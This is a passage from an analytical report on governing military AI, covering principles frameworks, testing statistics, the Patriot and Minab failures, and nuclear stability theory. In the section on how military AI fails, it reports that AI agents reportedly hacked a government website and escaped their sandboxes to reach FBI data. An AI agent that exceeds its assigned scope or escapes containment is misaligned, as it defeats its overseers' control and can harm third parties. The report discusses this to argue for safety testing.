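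Liivoja also found that none of the seven sets of principles he compared mentions predictability, although the International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed it as the standard for separating acceptable autonomous weapons from unacceptable ones. Unpredictability also worried Anthropic, the Pentagon and two of the judges in the dispute over Claude. Liivoja thinks the existing principles probably treat predictability as part of reliability, but he wants states to discuss what it means and how to assure it. The claim that existing principles already cover safety therefore depends heavily on a broad reading of "reliable".

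For stability, suppose the owner of the network that can track a rival's missile submarines follows *Pathways to Action* in full. The network passes its legal review and does very well in testing. The owner carries out the recommended risk assessment, which covers "legal, humanitarian and operational risks" and doesn't mention strategic risks. It then sends the rival a summary of its AI policy and proposes a hotline. Both steps are worth taking, but the network enters service as planned and the rival's submarines are no safer.

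Of the eight texts, only the 2023 Call to Action has a sentence, about not undermining stability, that an opponent of the network could quote against it. China endorsed that sentence and is still working on Transparent Ocean. Chinese officials could say that the project strengthens stability by protecting their own submarines, and the Call to Action gives no method for deciding whether a system undermines stability.

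The best defence of the frameworks is that stability is a relation between states, so it does not belong on a checklist for a single system, and diplomats should deal with it through confidence-building measures. Much of this is true, but it implies that law and ethics need a supplement. The officials who decide whether to buy a system may also never ask how a rival will react, and by the time diplomats discuss it, the money has been spent.

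Ethical officials also cannot be relied on to notice the danger. An official applying the five American principles would check for judgement, bias, auditability, testing and an off switch, but none of these checks requires examining the rival's forces.

### Which principles are still in force

NATO kept its six principles when it revised its AI strategy in 2024, and JSP 936 put the British principles into practice. The American position is less clear. The department's web page on its five principles is now in a "historical collection", with a warning that the information may be outdated.

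In the January 2026 memo, Secretary Hegseth neither mentioned nor rescinded the principles. He put the "any lawful use" clause and a ban on models with "ideological 'tuning'" under a heading about "clarifying" responsible AI, and ordered officials to align all existing AI policy with the memo. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) calls the principles "conspicuously absent" and warns that commanders may now interpret human control in different ways. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary on the memo, goes further, arguing that the new strategy turns oversight from a baseline into a negotiable exception.

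Some of the content returned under a different name in June, when President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. Two former officials, Nguyen and Horowitz, assess it in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen summarises its standard as requiring AI to be reliable enough to perform as required, robust beyond expected conditions, steerable to the commander's intent and controllable when it drifts. This is close to what the department meant by "reliable" and "governable" in 2020. Horowitz sees more continuity than change from the Biden administration's policy, though he doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out. The memorandum also orders a revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

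This history is a good argument for treating safety as a separate test. In 2020 officials classed testing and off switches as ethics. Six years later their successors regarded much talk of ethics as ideology, and for five months it was unclear how much of the safety content had survived. Commanders of any political outlook want weapons that work, so a requirement labelled as safety is easier to keep through a change of government. Restoring the safety content took a new presidential memorandum, though a defender of the frameworks might reply that it came back quickly.

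Compliance is a further difficulty. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Officials told the auditors that AI projects, including weapons, don't always follow the department's own guidelines closely. The projects surveyed included systems for recognising targets and for seeing through camouflage. The guidelines evidently still carry some weight if auditors measure projects against them, but a project can depart from them and continue.

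Military planners also seem to find the existing guidance insufficient. The Bloomberg News article *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reviews targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor. It also states that relying on AI exclusively would require "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but it doesn't supply any. The Pentagon had adopted a set of ethical principles six years earlier, so the planners may have thought those principles too ambiguous for this purpose.

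### RAND's three kinds of risk

In 2020, Morgan and colleagues used a broader classification in *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the US Air Force by the research institute RAND. They divided the risks of military AI into ethical, operational and strategic. The ethical category covered both law and ethics, including breaches of the laws of war, gaps in accountability and offences against human dignity. Operational risks concerned whether systems are reliable, how easily they fail in unfamiliar conditions and whether an enemy can hack or deceive them. Strategic risks included the possibility that AI would make war more likely, escalate existing conflicts or spread to malicious actors.

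The division is useful because each kind of risk needs different evidence. Lawyers and ethicists can examine how a force intends to use a system, and engineers can test it, but assessing strategic risk requires studying the other side. A team that is good at one of these jobs may be unable to do the others, and a favourable finding on one kind of risk is little evidence about the rest.

Morgan and colleagues did not turn their categories into tests that a system must pass. They recommended that the United States address the strategic risks by exploring confidence-building and risk-reduction measures with China and Russia, much as the REAIM states did later. Their scheme was still broader than the five principles the Pentagon adopted that year, which address many of RAND's ethical and operational risks but none of the strategic ones. A programme manager working from RAND's list would have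 had to write an entry on strategic risk, even if only to record that nobody had asked how China would respond.

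## The case for technical safety as a separate test, and how it could be measured

A system can pass its legal review, serve a purpose nobody objects to, and still kill people by accident. The Patriot batteries that shot down allied aircraft in 2003 were lawful, defensive weapons. Supporters of a separate safety test want evidence, before a system enters service, of what it might do besides its intended job, how often, and how much damage it would cause.

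They mean the software, data and staff together, since any of these can fail while the others work. A failure can endanger a force's own soldiers and its allies as well as civilians.

### How military AI fails

The best-understood failures happen in conditions unlike the training data. A learning model picks up statistical patterns from examples, and those patterns may not hold elsewhere. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, call this brittleness. Even changes that a person would think irrelevant can make performance collapse.

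Testing can make brittleness worse. Suppose developers train a weapon on data from many climates but test it only in temperate Europe, adjusting it after each test. Each adjustment fits the weapon more closely to European conditions, so it may get worse in the tropics even though the training data included them. The developers won't notice because they never test there.

An enemy looks for such weaknesses, using jamming, decoys and false signals. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on military AI, describes a low-tech example in his book *Four Battlegrounds*. Engineers from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent six days teaching a system to detect approaching Marines. Then they asked eight Marines to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one walked up disguised as a fir tree. The system detected none of the eight.

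Software can also work exactly as its designers intended but rely on a record that is no longer true. People are supposed to catch such errors, but automation bias makes them less likely to, especially when the system has been reliable. An officer who has checked 500 recommendations and found them all correct has little reason to check the next one closely. War on the Rocks warns that human review can then become a rubber stamp.

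Some failures arise only when automated systems interact. An article in Foreign Policy (2018) compares them to stock-market "flash crashes", in which trading programs react to one another and prices collapse within minutes. Regulators installed circuit breakers that halt trading in a falling share, but there is no equivalent on a battlefield. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine an armed system on a border that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. If the other side has also automated its patrols, the exchange may escalate even though each machine works as specified. The stability test covers the effect on relations between the two states.

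AI agents add another route. An agent is a model that pursues a goal by working out its own steps, and it may exceed the scope its operators assigned. Laboratories had several such incidents in the summer of 2026. According to War on the Rocks, Australia's prime minister disclosed in September that OpenAI's agents had reportedly hacked an Australian government website. OpenAI agents also reportedly escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and reached data on sites including the FBI's Crime Data Explorer.

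None of these was a military system. But the Pentagon announced in June that it was building a network of AI agents for commanders, Bloomberg News reported. An agent that exceeds its scope may carry out every step competently, so making it more capable can make the failure more serious. A tester who measures only how often the agent completes its task would miss this failure.

### The Patriot shootdowns

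On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border mistook a returning British Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. British investigators found several causes. The software's criteria for such missiles were too broad for the threat from Iraq. The aircraft's electronic identification signal had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so its crew could not see the wider air picture. They had about a minute to decide, and the US Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system.

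Within two days, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to him. No one was hurt. On 2 April another battery's radar showed a missile that did not exist. Interference between the radars of neighbouring batteries is a suspected cause. Accounts differ in detail, but the crew had apparently kept their launchers on standby as a precaution. When they made the launchers ready, the system was still in automatic mode and fired, destroying a US Navy F/A-18.

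The Patriot used rules written by engineers, not machine learning, so the case is only a partial guide to modern AI. It is still useful because no single fault explains the deaths in either incident. A slightly different classification rule, a working identification signal or a more sceptical crew might have saved the Tornado. Engineers could find the faulty rule and tighten it, but a neural network has no such rule to edit, so they would have to retrain it and then check what else had changed.

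### The school strike in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. The Pentagon's investigators found that 123 children died, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, and that Iranian state media put the toll at no fewer than 168 children and 14 teachers.

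President Trump tried to blame Iran, but by 11 March a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). More than 120 days after the strike, the administration still had not directly accepted the blame or formally released any findings, the Associated Press (2026) reported. Much of what follows therefore comes from unnamed officials.

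The mistake was years old. The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, but satellite images showed a wall between the two by 2017, and a football pitch and playground markings by 2018. According to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* (2026), an American analyst recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as military.

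There was a later chance to catch the error. Straight Arrow News relays a CNN report that the targeting systems carried warnings about outdated records and that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". A White House official told CNN that the investigation was continuing and that the United States does not target civilians.

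AI's role is in dispute. War on the Rocks repeats a report that an algorithm identified the target. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) concludes that the available reporting doesn't establish that AI independently decided to attack the school. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that nothing showed that its software was at fault. The company has since built tools to recheck the intelligence behind a target.

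The United States made a similar mistake without AI in 1999, when flawed intelligence led its forces to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The CIA director admitted to Congress that database maintenance had suffered as his workforce was "spread thin", according to TRT World. At Minab, AI probably mattered most because it allowed a faster pace, which officials said left less time for checks. The Pentagon had also cut about 90% of its programme for preventing civilian harm, according to ProPublica reporting cited by Straight Arrow News. It had reduced Central Command's team from ten people to one before refilling a few posts.

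People who think the law is enough can reasonably cite this case as support. Commanders have a legal duty to verify targets, and a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. But that finding came months after the children died, and leaving two databases unconnected in 2019 did not violate the law of war.

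A test of Maven alone would not have helped either, since there is no evidence that it malfunctioned. Engineers would have had to test the whole process, for example by planting an outdated record and watching whether anyone caught it. Staff seem to have thought that the software would detect outdated records, while the company that made it thought this was the staff's job.

### Accidents as a danger that rivals share

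Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, made the broadest argument for taking military accidents seriously in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He accepts that the United States has good reasons to seek technological superiority but denies that superiority amounts to security. He argues that complex, opaque, novel and interacting technologies will produce accidents, and that the military will sometimes lose control of what it has created.

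Deterrence discourages deliberate attacks but does not prevent malfunctions. New technologies also spread quickly to other states, whose safety standards and budgets may well be lower. Danzig concludes that progress towards superiority is likely to increase the risk of accidents. He therefore wants the United States to help its opponents keep control of their systems through agreed reporting systems, shared controls, common contingency plans, norms and treaties.

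How far rivals share the danger depends on the technology. Danzig's examples include pathogens and computer viruses, which cross borders easily. In 2017 Russian military hackers aimed the NotPetya malware at Ukraine, but it spread around the world and hit companies in Russia too. A faulty target recogniser mostly endangers whoever is in front of it, and a government might even see an advantage in its enemy having one. Rivals then have a weaker shared interest in safety, which comes mainly from the chance that an accident will look like an attack.

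Danzig also thinks that keeping humans "in the loop" brings little benefit, and less as time goes on. The Patriot crews and the commanders at Minab are evidence for this, though neither case shows how many errors human reviewers caught. He believes that nobody can reliably estimate the risks, which is a problem for a numerical test, but most of his practical advice doesn't require an estimate. He wants the military to assume that it will suffer accidents, plan for them as it plans for attacks, and design systems that limit the damage and recover.

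### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The United States already has something close to a safety test for one class of weapon. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, replaced a 2012 version. Its stated purpose is to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". These are uses of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage.

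The definition of failure covers human error, poor interaction between people and machines, coding mistakes, jamming, decoys, cyberattacks and unanticipated battlefield situations. Most of the routes described above would count as failures.

Developers must verify weapons rigorously and test them under realistic conditions, against an enemy that adapts. An autonomous weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for further input. Its controls must be easy to understand and include clear steps for switching functions off. After the weapon enters service, developers must test changes to its software and watch for changes in its surroundings that require more testing.

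Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Each time, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check the design or the test results, along with a legal review. So the department already treats legality as one requirement among several, and these officials can stop a weapon that the lawyers have cleared. When the department announced the 2023 version, its deputy secretary named safety as an aim alongside responsible and lawful use.

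Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, are exempt from the senior reviews. So are operator-supervised defences against missile attacks on bases and crewed vehicles, a category that seems to include the Patriot's main job. Both kinds must still be tested. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need.

A bigger limitation is that the directive does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities or to systems that are not weapons. It therefore does not cover Maven, which is decision-support software, and would not cover a military version of the agents that escaped their sandboxes. Simmons-Edler and colleagues instead want extra oversight for any system that depends on machine learning, carries the risks particular to it, and contributes to decisions about lethal force with some autonomy, even if it only advises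 a human. This boundary would probably include Maven, which makes it a better one for a safety test.

The directive does not set an acceptable failure rate. It sensibly defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not as reaching the lowest possible risk by never attacking anything. The drafters evidently saw that they had left the acceptable level open, since they assigned the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

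Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new definition of an unintended engagement potentially troublesome. The 2012 version covered force "resulting in damage to" unintended people or objects, while the current one covers force "against" them. Read narrowly, the new definition might no longer cover a person hit by a weapon aimed at something else. Its reference to unacceptable collateral damage should still cover the worst of these cases, but that again depends on what the department finds acceptable.

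The directive's future became uncertain in June 2026, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war 90 days to update it and ordered a review every year after that. The update must be consistent with policies of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and of testing rigorously. The secretary must decide whether the senior reviews count as an unnecessary barrier. President Trump also gave officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods. The memorandum requires robustness beyond expected conditions, which is stricter than anything in the 2020 principles.

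### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and testers run *n* independent trials in conditions like those of real use. The probability that they see no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If they see none, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

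The table below applies the rule. The last column shows how many times the system would fail at that rate over 13,000 uses, the number of targets American and Israeli forces hit in the first month of the Iran war.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 13,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 1,300 |
| 300 | about 1% | 130 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 13 |
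| 30,000 | about 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 1 or 2 |

These are upper bounds, so the true rate after 300 clean trials could be far below 1%, but 300 trials are too few to establish that. At 20 live trials a day, 30,000 trials would take more than four years, and a single failure would raise the number needed to about 47,000. Testers would need 1,000 clean trials every day to support a bound of 1 in 10,000 for a new model within Hegseth's 30-day target.

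Small failure rates matter because armed forces use some systems very often. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, noted in its 2005 review of the Patriot's performance that coalition aircraft had flown 41,000 sorties past some 60 batteries. This gave the batteries possibly millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely error could be expected to occur.

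The rule of three also assumes independent trials, which are hard to arrange. Suppose a team flies a drone ten times over each of 30 test sites, and whether it recognises its target depends almost entirely on the site. The team has 300 results but only about 30 independent ones, so the bound is nearly 10%, not 1%. Simulations have the same problem on a larger scale. If a simulator renders smoke incorrectly, all 30,000 runs it completes overnight will contain the same error.

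Failures in war aren't independent. A thousand drones with the same software have the same blind spots, so they may all fail together, whereas ten human gunners make different mistakes and one may notice another's. Comparing a system's average error rate with a person's is a reasonable place to start, but approving the system just because its rate is lower can be misleading.

The other assumption, that trials resemble real use, fails because an enemy chooses some of the conditions. DARPA's system had six days to learn what approaching Marines looked like, then failed against all eight of them as soon as they tried to beat it. More days of walking Marines would have produced more clean results without revealing the weakness. An enemy can learn how to raise a machine's failure rate in war, so the rate isn't roughly fixed as it is for a light bulb. Testers can hire a "red team" to play the enemy,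 but a clean record against it covers only the tricks the team thought of.

So the arithmetic is more useful for rejecting claims than for proving safety. If a contractor claims an error rate of one in 10,000 after 300 trials, it has run about a hundredth of the trials needed to support that claim, even on the most generous assumptions.

The Pentagon's system-safety standard, Military Standard 882E, has engineers rate each hazard by severity and probability, and greater risks need approval from more senior officials. For software, however, it warns that failure probabilities are very hard to determine, so it bases the amount of analysis and testing on how much control the software has over the hazard. This is a sound principle for AI too, since a program that can release a weapon should need much stronger evidence of safety than one that suggests a route for a fuel truck.

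### What a safety case adds

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. British defence standards have required safety cases for many years, and the nuclear and offshore oil industries use them too. Trials are one kind of evidence, but the people making the argument must also explain why the trials are relevant and list what they have assumed.

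For example, the developers of a drone that recognises military vehicles might claim that, in daylight over open farmland, it will attack a civilian vehicle less than once in 10,000 engagements. They could divide this into four smaller claims: the recogniser is wrong less than once in 100 times; a separate check with a different sensor misses fewer than one in 100 of those mistakes; the drone holds fire when it leaves farmland or the light fades; and an operator can abort the attack until the last few seconds.

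If the recogniser and the check fail independently, their combined error rate is about 1 in 10,000. The developers could support the error rate claimed for each part with around 300 failure-free trials, plus some allowance for combining two uncertain numbers, instead of running 30,000 on the whole system. They would need to test the check on cases that fooled the recogniser. They could examine the other claims by inspecting the code and deliberately breaking parts to see what happens.

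How much protection several safeguards provide together depends on whether they are independent. At Minab, the software and the people reviewing its output relied on the same outdated database, so the review added much less protection than it appeared to. A good safety case would have had to include the claim that the database was current, and a reviewer could have asked how anyone knew that. The main advantage of a safety case over a set of test results is that it gives a sceptical outsider specific claims to challenge. If one of those claims stops being true, the approval should lapse until somebody has repaired the argument.

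People can also treat safety cases as paperwork. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the relevant danger. The people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. Safety cases therefore need reviewers who are competent to judge them and independent enough to reject them.

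### Who does the testing

In the United States, the most independent reviewer of weapons tests has been the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an office Congress created in 1983 so that the armed services would not be the only judges of their own weapons. Under Directive 3000.09, it evaluates whether the autonomous weapons it oversees have met the standards for realistic testing. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff, and ended its contractor support. He said the cuts would remove duplication and save more than $300 million a year.

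The department is giving more responsibility for testing to the organisations that field the weapons. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth set up Project Agincourt, a plan for a new command for autonomous warfare. According to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, a joint task force involved in the project is responsible for operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill would go further by creating a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority to conduct operational tests.

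Testers who work with operators learn sooner what goes wrong in the field, and drone software changes too fast for a report that takes a year. But an organisation whose success depends on deploying weapons has an obvious incentive to interpret doubtful results favourably. Testers could still work with operators while an outside office kept the power to examine the data and object. That office would need more staff than the present one has.

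War on the Rocks calls for mandatory testing and more openness about how Britain's armed forces deploy AI, as the country prepares to spend more than $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030. It acknowledges that even rigorous, continuous testing will not prevent all harm. British evaluators also depend on trust and goodwill for access to the leading American models. A country that can't inspect a model can still test the complete weapon, but it will find it harder to work out why the weapon fails or whether an update has changed it.

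Britain may do better on the realism of its trials. An agreement in August 2026 gave it access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military systems on battlefield data. If evaluators withhold some of that data from developers, they can test systems against conditions that a real enemy created, though the data will still cover only the last few months of one war.

### Is safety just reliability?

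A separate safety test may seem redundant, because armed forces already want weapons that work. A commander has no use for a drone that attacks the wrong vehicle, and soldiers soon abandon equipment they don't trust. The Pentagon imposes some strict requirements without outside pressure. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a software policy that took effect in September 2026 treats AI-generated code as unverified and requires a human to approve changes to safety-critical functions.

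Safety and reliability overlap a great deal, but the Patriot shows that they can differ. The Defense Science Board credited it with destroying all nine ballistic missiles it engaged in 2003, so it was reliable at the job the army had bought it for. Its dangerous errors involved aircraft it should have left alone. Engineers can often reduce missed targets by accepting more mistaken firings, or the reverse, and an army that fears incoming missiles will prefer a system that fires too readily. A separate safety test requires somebody to measure the mistaken firings too, and to say how many are acceptable.

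Armed forces also don't suffer all the harm their mistakes cause. Friendly fire hurts the force that bought the weapon, but when a force attacks the wrong building, much of the harm falls on people who have no say in its budget.

Competition adds pressure to field systems early. Scharre argued in *Foreign Affairs* (2019) that the greatest danger for each country is less falling behind in AI than a perceived race leading everyone to deploy unsafe systems. His *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) denies that there is an AI arms race but warns that believing in one could lead competitors to cut corners on testing. A general who wants a reliable weapon may still accept an unfinished one if he thinks the enemy will soon have its own.

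This prediction about incentives doesn't prove that any particular army has cut corners. But Hegseth's memo of 28 September 2026 on defences against drones shows how the pressure can enter official procedure. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and approvers will grant interim approval when testing points to low or manageable risk. The memo also bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk.

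Much of this is defensible. Drones kill soldiers who are waiting for protection, so delay is a safety risk, and repeating an identical review wastes time. The department's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, also says that the memo does not authorise compromising the safety of the public or service members. But it is hard to decide what counts as the same use, since a brittle system may behave differently at a base with different weather and different aircraft overhead.

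The memo also puts most of the burden of explanation on officials who refuse requests. They must sign a written reason and send it to a joint task force. If an official takes more than 30 days, the matter is reported to Hegseth's office. Neither account of the memo mentions a similar duty for approvals. A safety test would require a signed reason for those too, stating the number of trials, the trial conditions and the failure rate the official was willing to accept.

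## The case for strategic stability as a separate test

Supporters of a separate stability test think the greatest harm from military AI could be a war that no single unlawful act or malfunction caused. A nuclear war would kill far more people than any unlawful strike, and the reasons to start one could build up through deployments and alerts that were each lawful. A review that examines one system or use at a time would miss this buildup.

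According to CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a study of uncrewed ships and aircraft in the Indo-Pacific, few major wars have begun by accident, although there have been close calls such as the Cuban Missile Crisis. The scarcity of examples is some reason to doubt the argument for a separate stability test, and it means the argument relies heavily on theory, much of it from the early nuclear age, about how two governments that both prefer peace can end up fighting.

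### How fear of an attack can cause one

The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other may be thinking the same. In his RAND paper *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Schelling asked whether two rational governments could attack each other for the same reason.

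In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) found that such fears do not feed on each other without limit between two calculating players. He gave each player some chance of attacking irrationally, perhaps through madness or a mechanical mistake, and let both know what those chances were. He valued peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, simultaneous attacks at 0 and being surprised at −0.5. When each player had a 20% chance of attacking irrationally, both still preferred to wait. When one player's chance was 80%, the other did better by attacking, and the first player, knowing this, attacked too. With these values, attacking becomes the better choice once the other player's chance of attacking irrationally exceeds 50%.

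The danger of an attack can appear suddenly. One side's ability to find the other's missiles could improve for years without affecting anyone's decisions, and then a small further improvement could make attacking seem sensible to a government.

If fear makes an armed householder more likely to shoot, the burglar he faces has more to fear, and the risk grows as each reacts to the other. Schelling pointed out that a warning system can produce the same spiral even when its owners are calm. Its operators may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking plane, and with a given system, reducing one error increases the risk of the other. A government that becomes more worried about an attack will accept weaker evidence of one. This makes a false alarm more likely, which gives its rival a reason to do the same. Both would be better off if they agreed to make their systems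 less sensitive, but neither can easily check the other's settings, and a threshold in software would be at least as hard to check.

Schelling's remedy was to protect weapons rather than people. If both sides' retaliatory forces could survive an attack, neither would gain much by striking first or need to react quickly to a doubtful alarm. This reasoning led him to consider a weapon that could hurt only people profoundly defensive, because nobody could use it to disarm an opponent. IHL forbids attacks on civilians, so stability theory can favour a threat that no one could lawfully carry out. Schelling also thought the US Navy should search hard for ways to detect submarines while hoping that no such ways existed.

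He also showed that more missiles can be safer than fewer. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. The middle column below gives Schelling's figures for an attacker who cannot see which missiles he has already destroyed. The last column applies the same odds to an attacker who can see which missiles survive each salvo and aims only at those.

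| Missiles the defender owns | Attacking missiles needed without reconnaissance | Attacking missiles needed with reconnaissance |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | about 200 | about 200 |
| 400 | about 800 | about 600 |
| 800 | about 2,400 | about 1,400 |

Software that searched satellite images quickly enough to guide the next salvo would therefore remove much of the protection that large numbers provide. The attacker would not have to build a single extra missile, so inspectors who counted missiles would notice nothing. (In practice the defender would probably fire back between salvos, so an attacker couldn't rely on the full saving.)

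These ideas changed what people meant by arms control. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Schelling and Morton Halperin defined it as military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, to limit its violence if it came, and to reduce the cost of preparing for it. Cutting the number of weapons was only one possible method. *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (Schelling, 2005), first published in 1960, presents such cooperation as part of a national military policy, not a renunciation of it. Elsewhere, Schelling gives the example of two distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. By the same reasoning, a state may gain by paying for a better warning system for its enemy.

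Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained that states that want only to be safe may still arm against each other, because many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less secure. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could cut off Germany's trade and colonies. The British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, thought the German fleet could only be a threat, since naval superiority would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no naval victory would bring the British nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half correct, because the British often overlooked how much Germany stood to lose at sea.

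Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma most strongly. A state that a surprise attack could destroy may have to react to the slightest provocation, whereas one that could survive the attack can wait for clearer evidence. He also thought that the dilemma eases when defence has the advantage and when defensive forces look different from offensive ones. AI makes the two kinds of force harder to tell apart, because a drone looks much the same whatever its software is designed to do.

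### When striking first looks better

A small model shows how tracking technology could affect a government's decision. Suppose the government must either strike now or wait. Striking first costs it *F*, because the rival will retaliate with whatever survives. Being struck first costs *S*, peace costs 0, and the government puts the chance that its rival will attack at *p*. If it waits, it suffers *S* with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, so the expected cost of waiting is *pS*. Striking looks better when *pS* is greater than *F*, which is the same as:

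*p* > *F*/*S*

If *S* is 100 and *F* is 60, the government will wait unless it thinks the chance of an attack is above 0.6. Now suppose that AI helps it to track most of its rival's missile submarines and mobile launchers. Fewer would survive to retaliate, so *F* falls to 20 and the threshold falls to 0.2. If an ambiguous radar signal then raises *p* to 0.3, the government has a reason to strike, whereas before it would have waited.

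The rival's position changes too, although it has built nothing. It can infer that its opponent now needs less provocation to attack, so it has reason to raise its own estimate of *p*. Being struck first is also worse for a state that could no longer hit back and would have to accept the attacker's terms. If the rival's *S* rises from 100 to 150 while its *F* stays at 60, its threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.4.

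The model is a simplified version of one in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, a RAND paper by Daniel Ellsberg (1960). Ellsberg called the threshold the "critical risk" and applied it to a proposal to base unprotected medium-range missiles in Europe. The missiles would have made an American first strike more effective, but they would have added little to deterrence because the Soviet Union could have destroyed them on the ground. The United States would have had more to gain by striking first, and the Soviet Union more to lose by waiting. Missile submarines reduced the Soviet incentive to strike first, because a surprise attack could not destroy them.

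All the numbers above are illustrative, since nobody can measure such losses on a common scale. The model also treats *p* as fixed, though much of it is a guess about what the other side is guessing. Real governments have more than two choices. They can disperse their bombers, send submarines to sea or call the rival, and waiting may bring better information. Leaders may also refuse to kill millions of people, whatever the result of the calculation. On the other hand, peace may bring losses for a government that is being defeated in a conventional war. If the loss from peace is 10 instead of 0, the threshold in the tracking example drops from 0.2 to about 0.11.

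Ellsberg claimed only that his version helped people ask useful questions. He complained that policymakers tended to reject such models as too simple and then rely on much cruder ones they had never written down. An official who approves a tracking network because it "strengthens deterrence" is relying on one of these cruder models, which leaves out how the network affects the other side's reasons for waiting.

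### How military AI could make war more likely

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre warned in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) that AI could cause trouble between states even if armed forces managed to make it robust and secure.

Threats to second-strike forces are the most direct route, because they lower *F*. Road-mobile missile launchers get less attention than submarines but may be easier to find, since satellites can photograph land far more easily than they can search the sea. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025) warn in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that AI could improve the tracking of mobile launchers and the guidance of long-range conventional missiles at the same time. A state with both capabilities could threaten its rival's nuclear forces without using nuclear weapons, which would give the rival a reason to launch early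 in a crisis. A rule that kept AI out of nuclear command would not prevent this, because every system involved could be conventional.

AI could also leave leaders less time to discover that they have misjudged *p*. Some Chinese scholars expect a battlefield "singularity", and some American scholars expect "hyperwar". Both terms describe combat that is too fast for people to control. Horowitz and Scharre point out that commanders might reluctantly hand decisions to machines because they expect to lose if they are slower than the enemy. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that rushed decisions may also be worse, because an algorithm's menu of responses may leave out more creative ways to end a crisis and people under stress are prone to automation bias.

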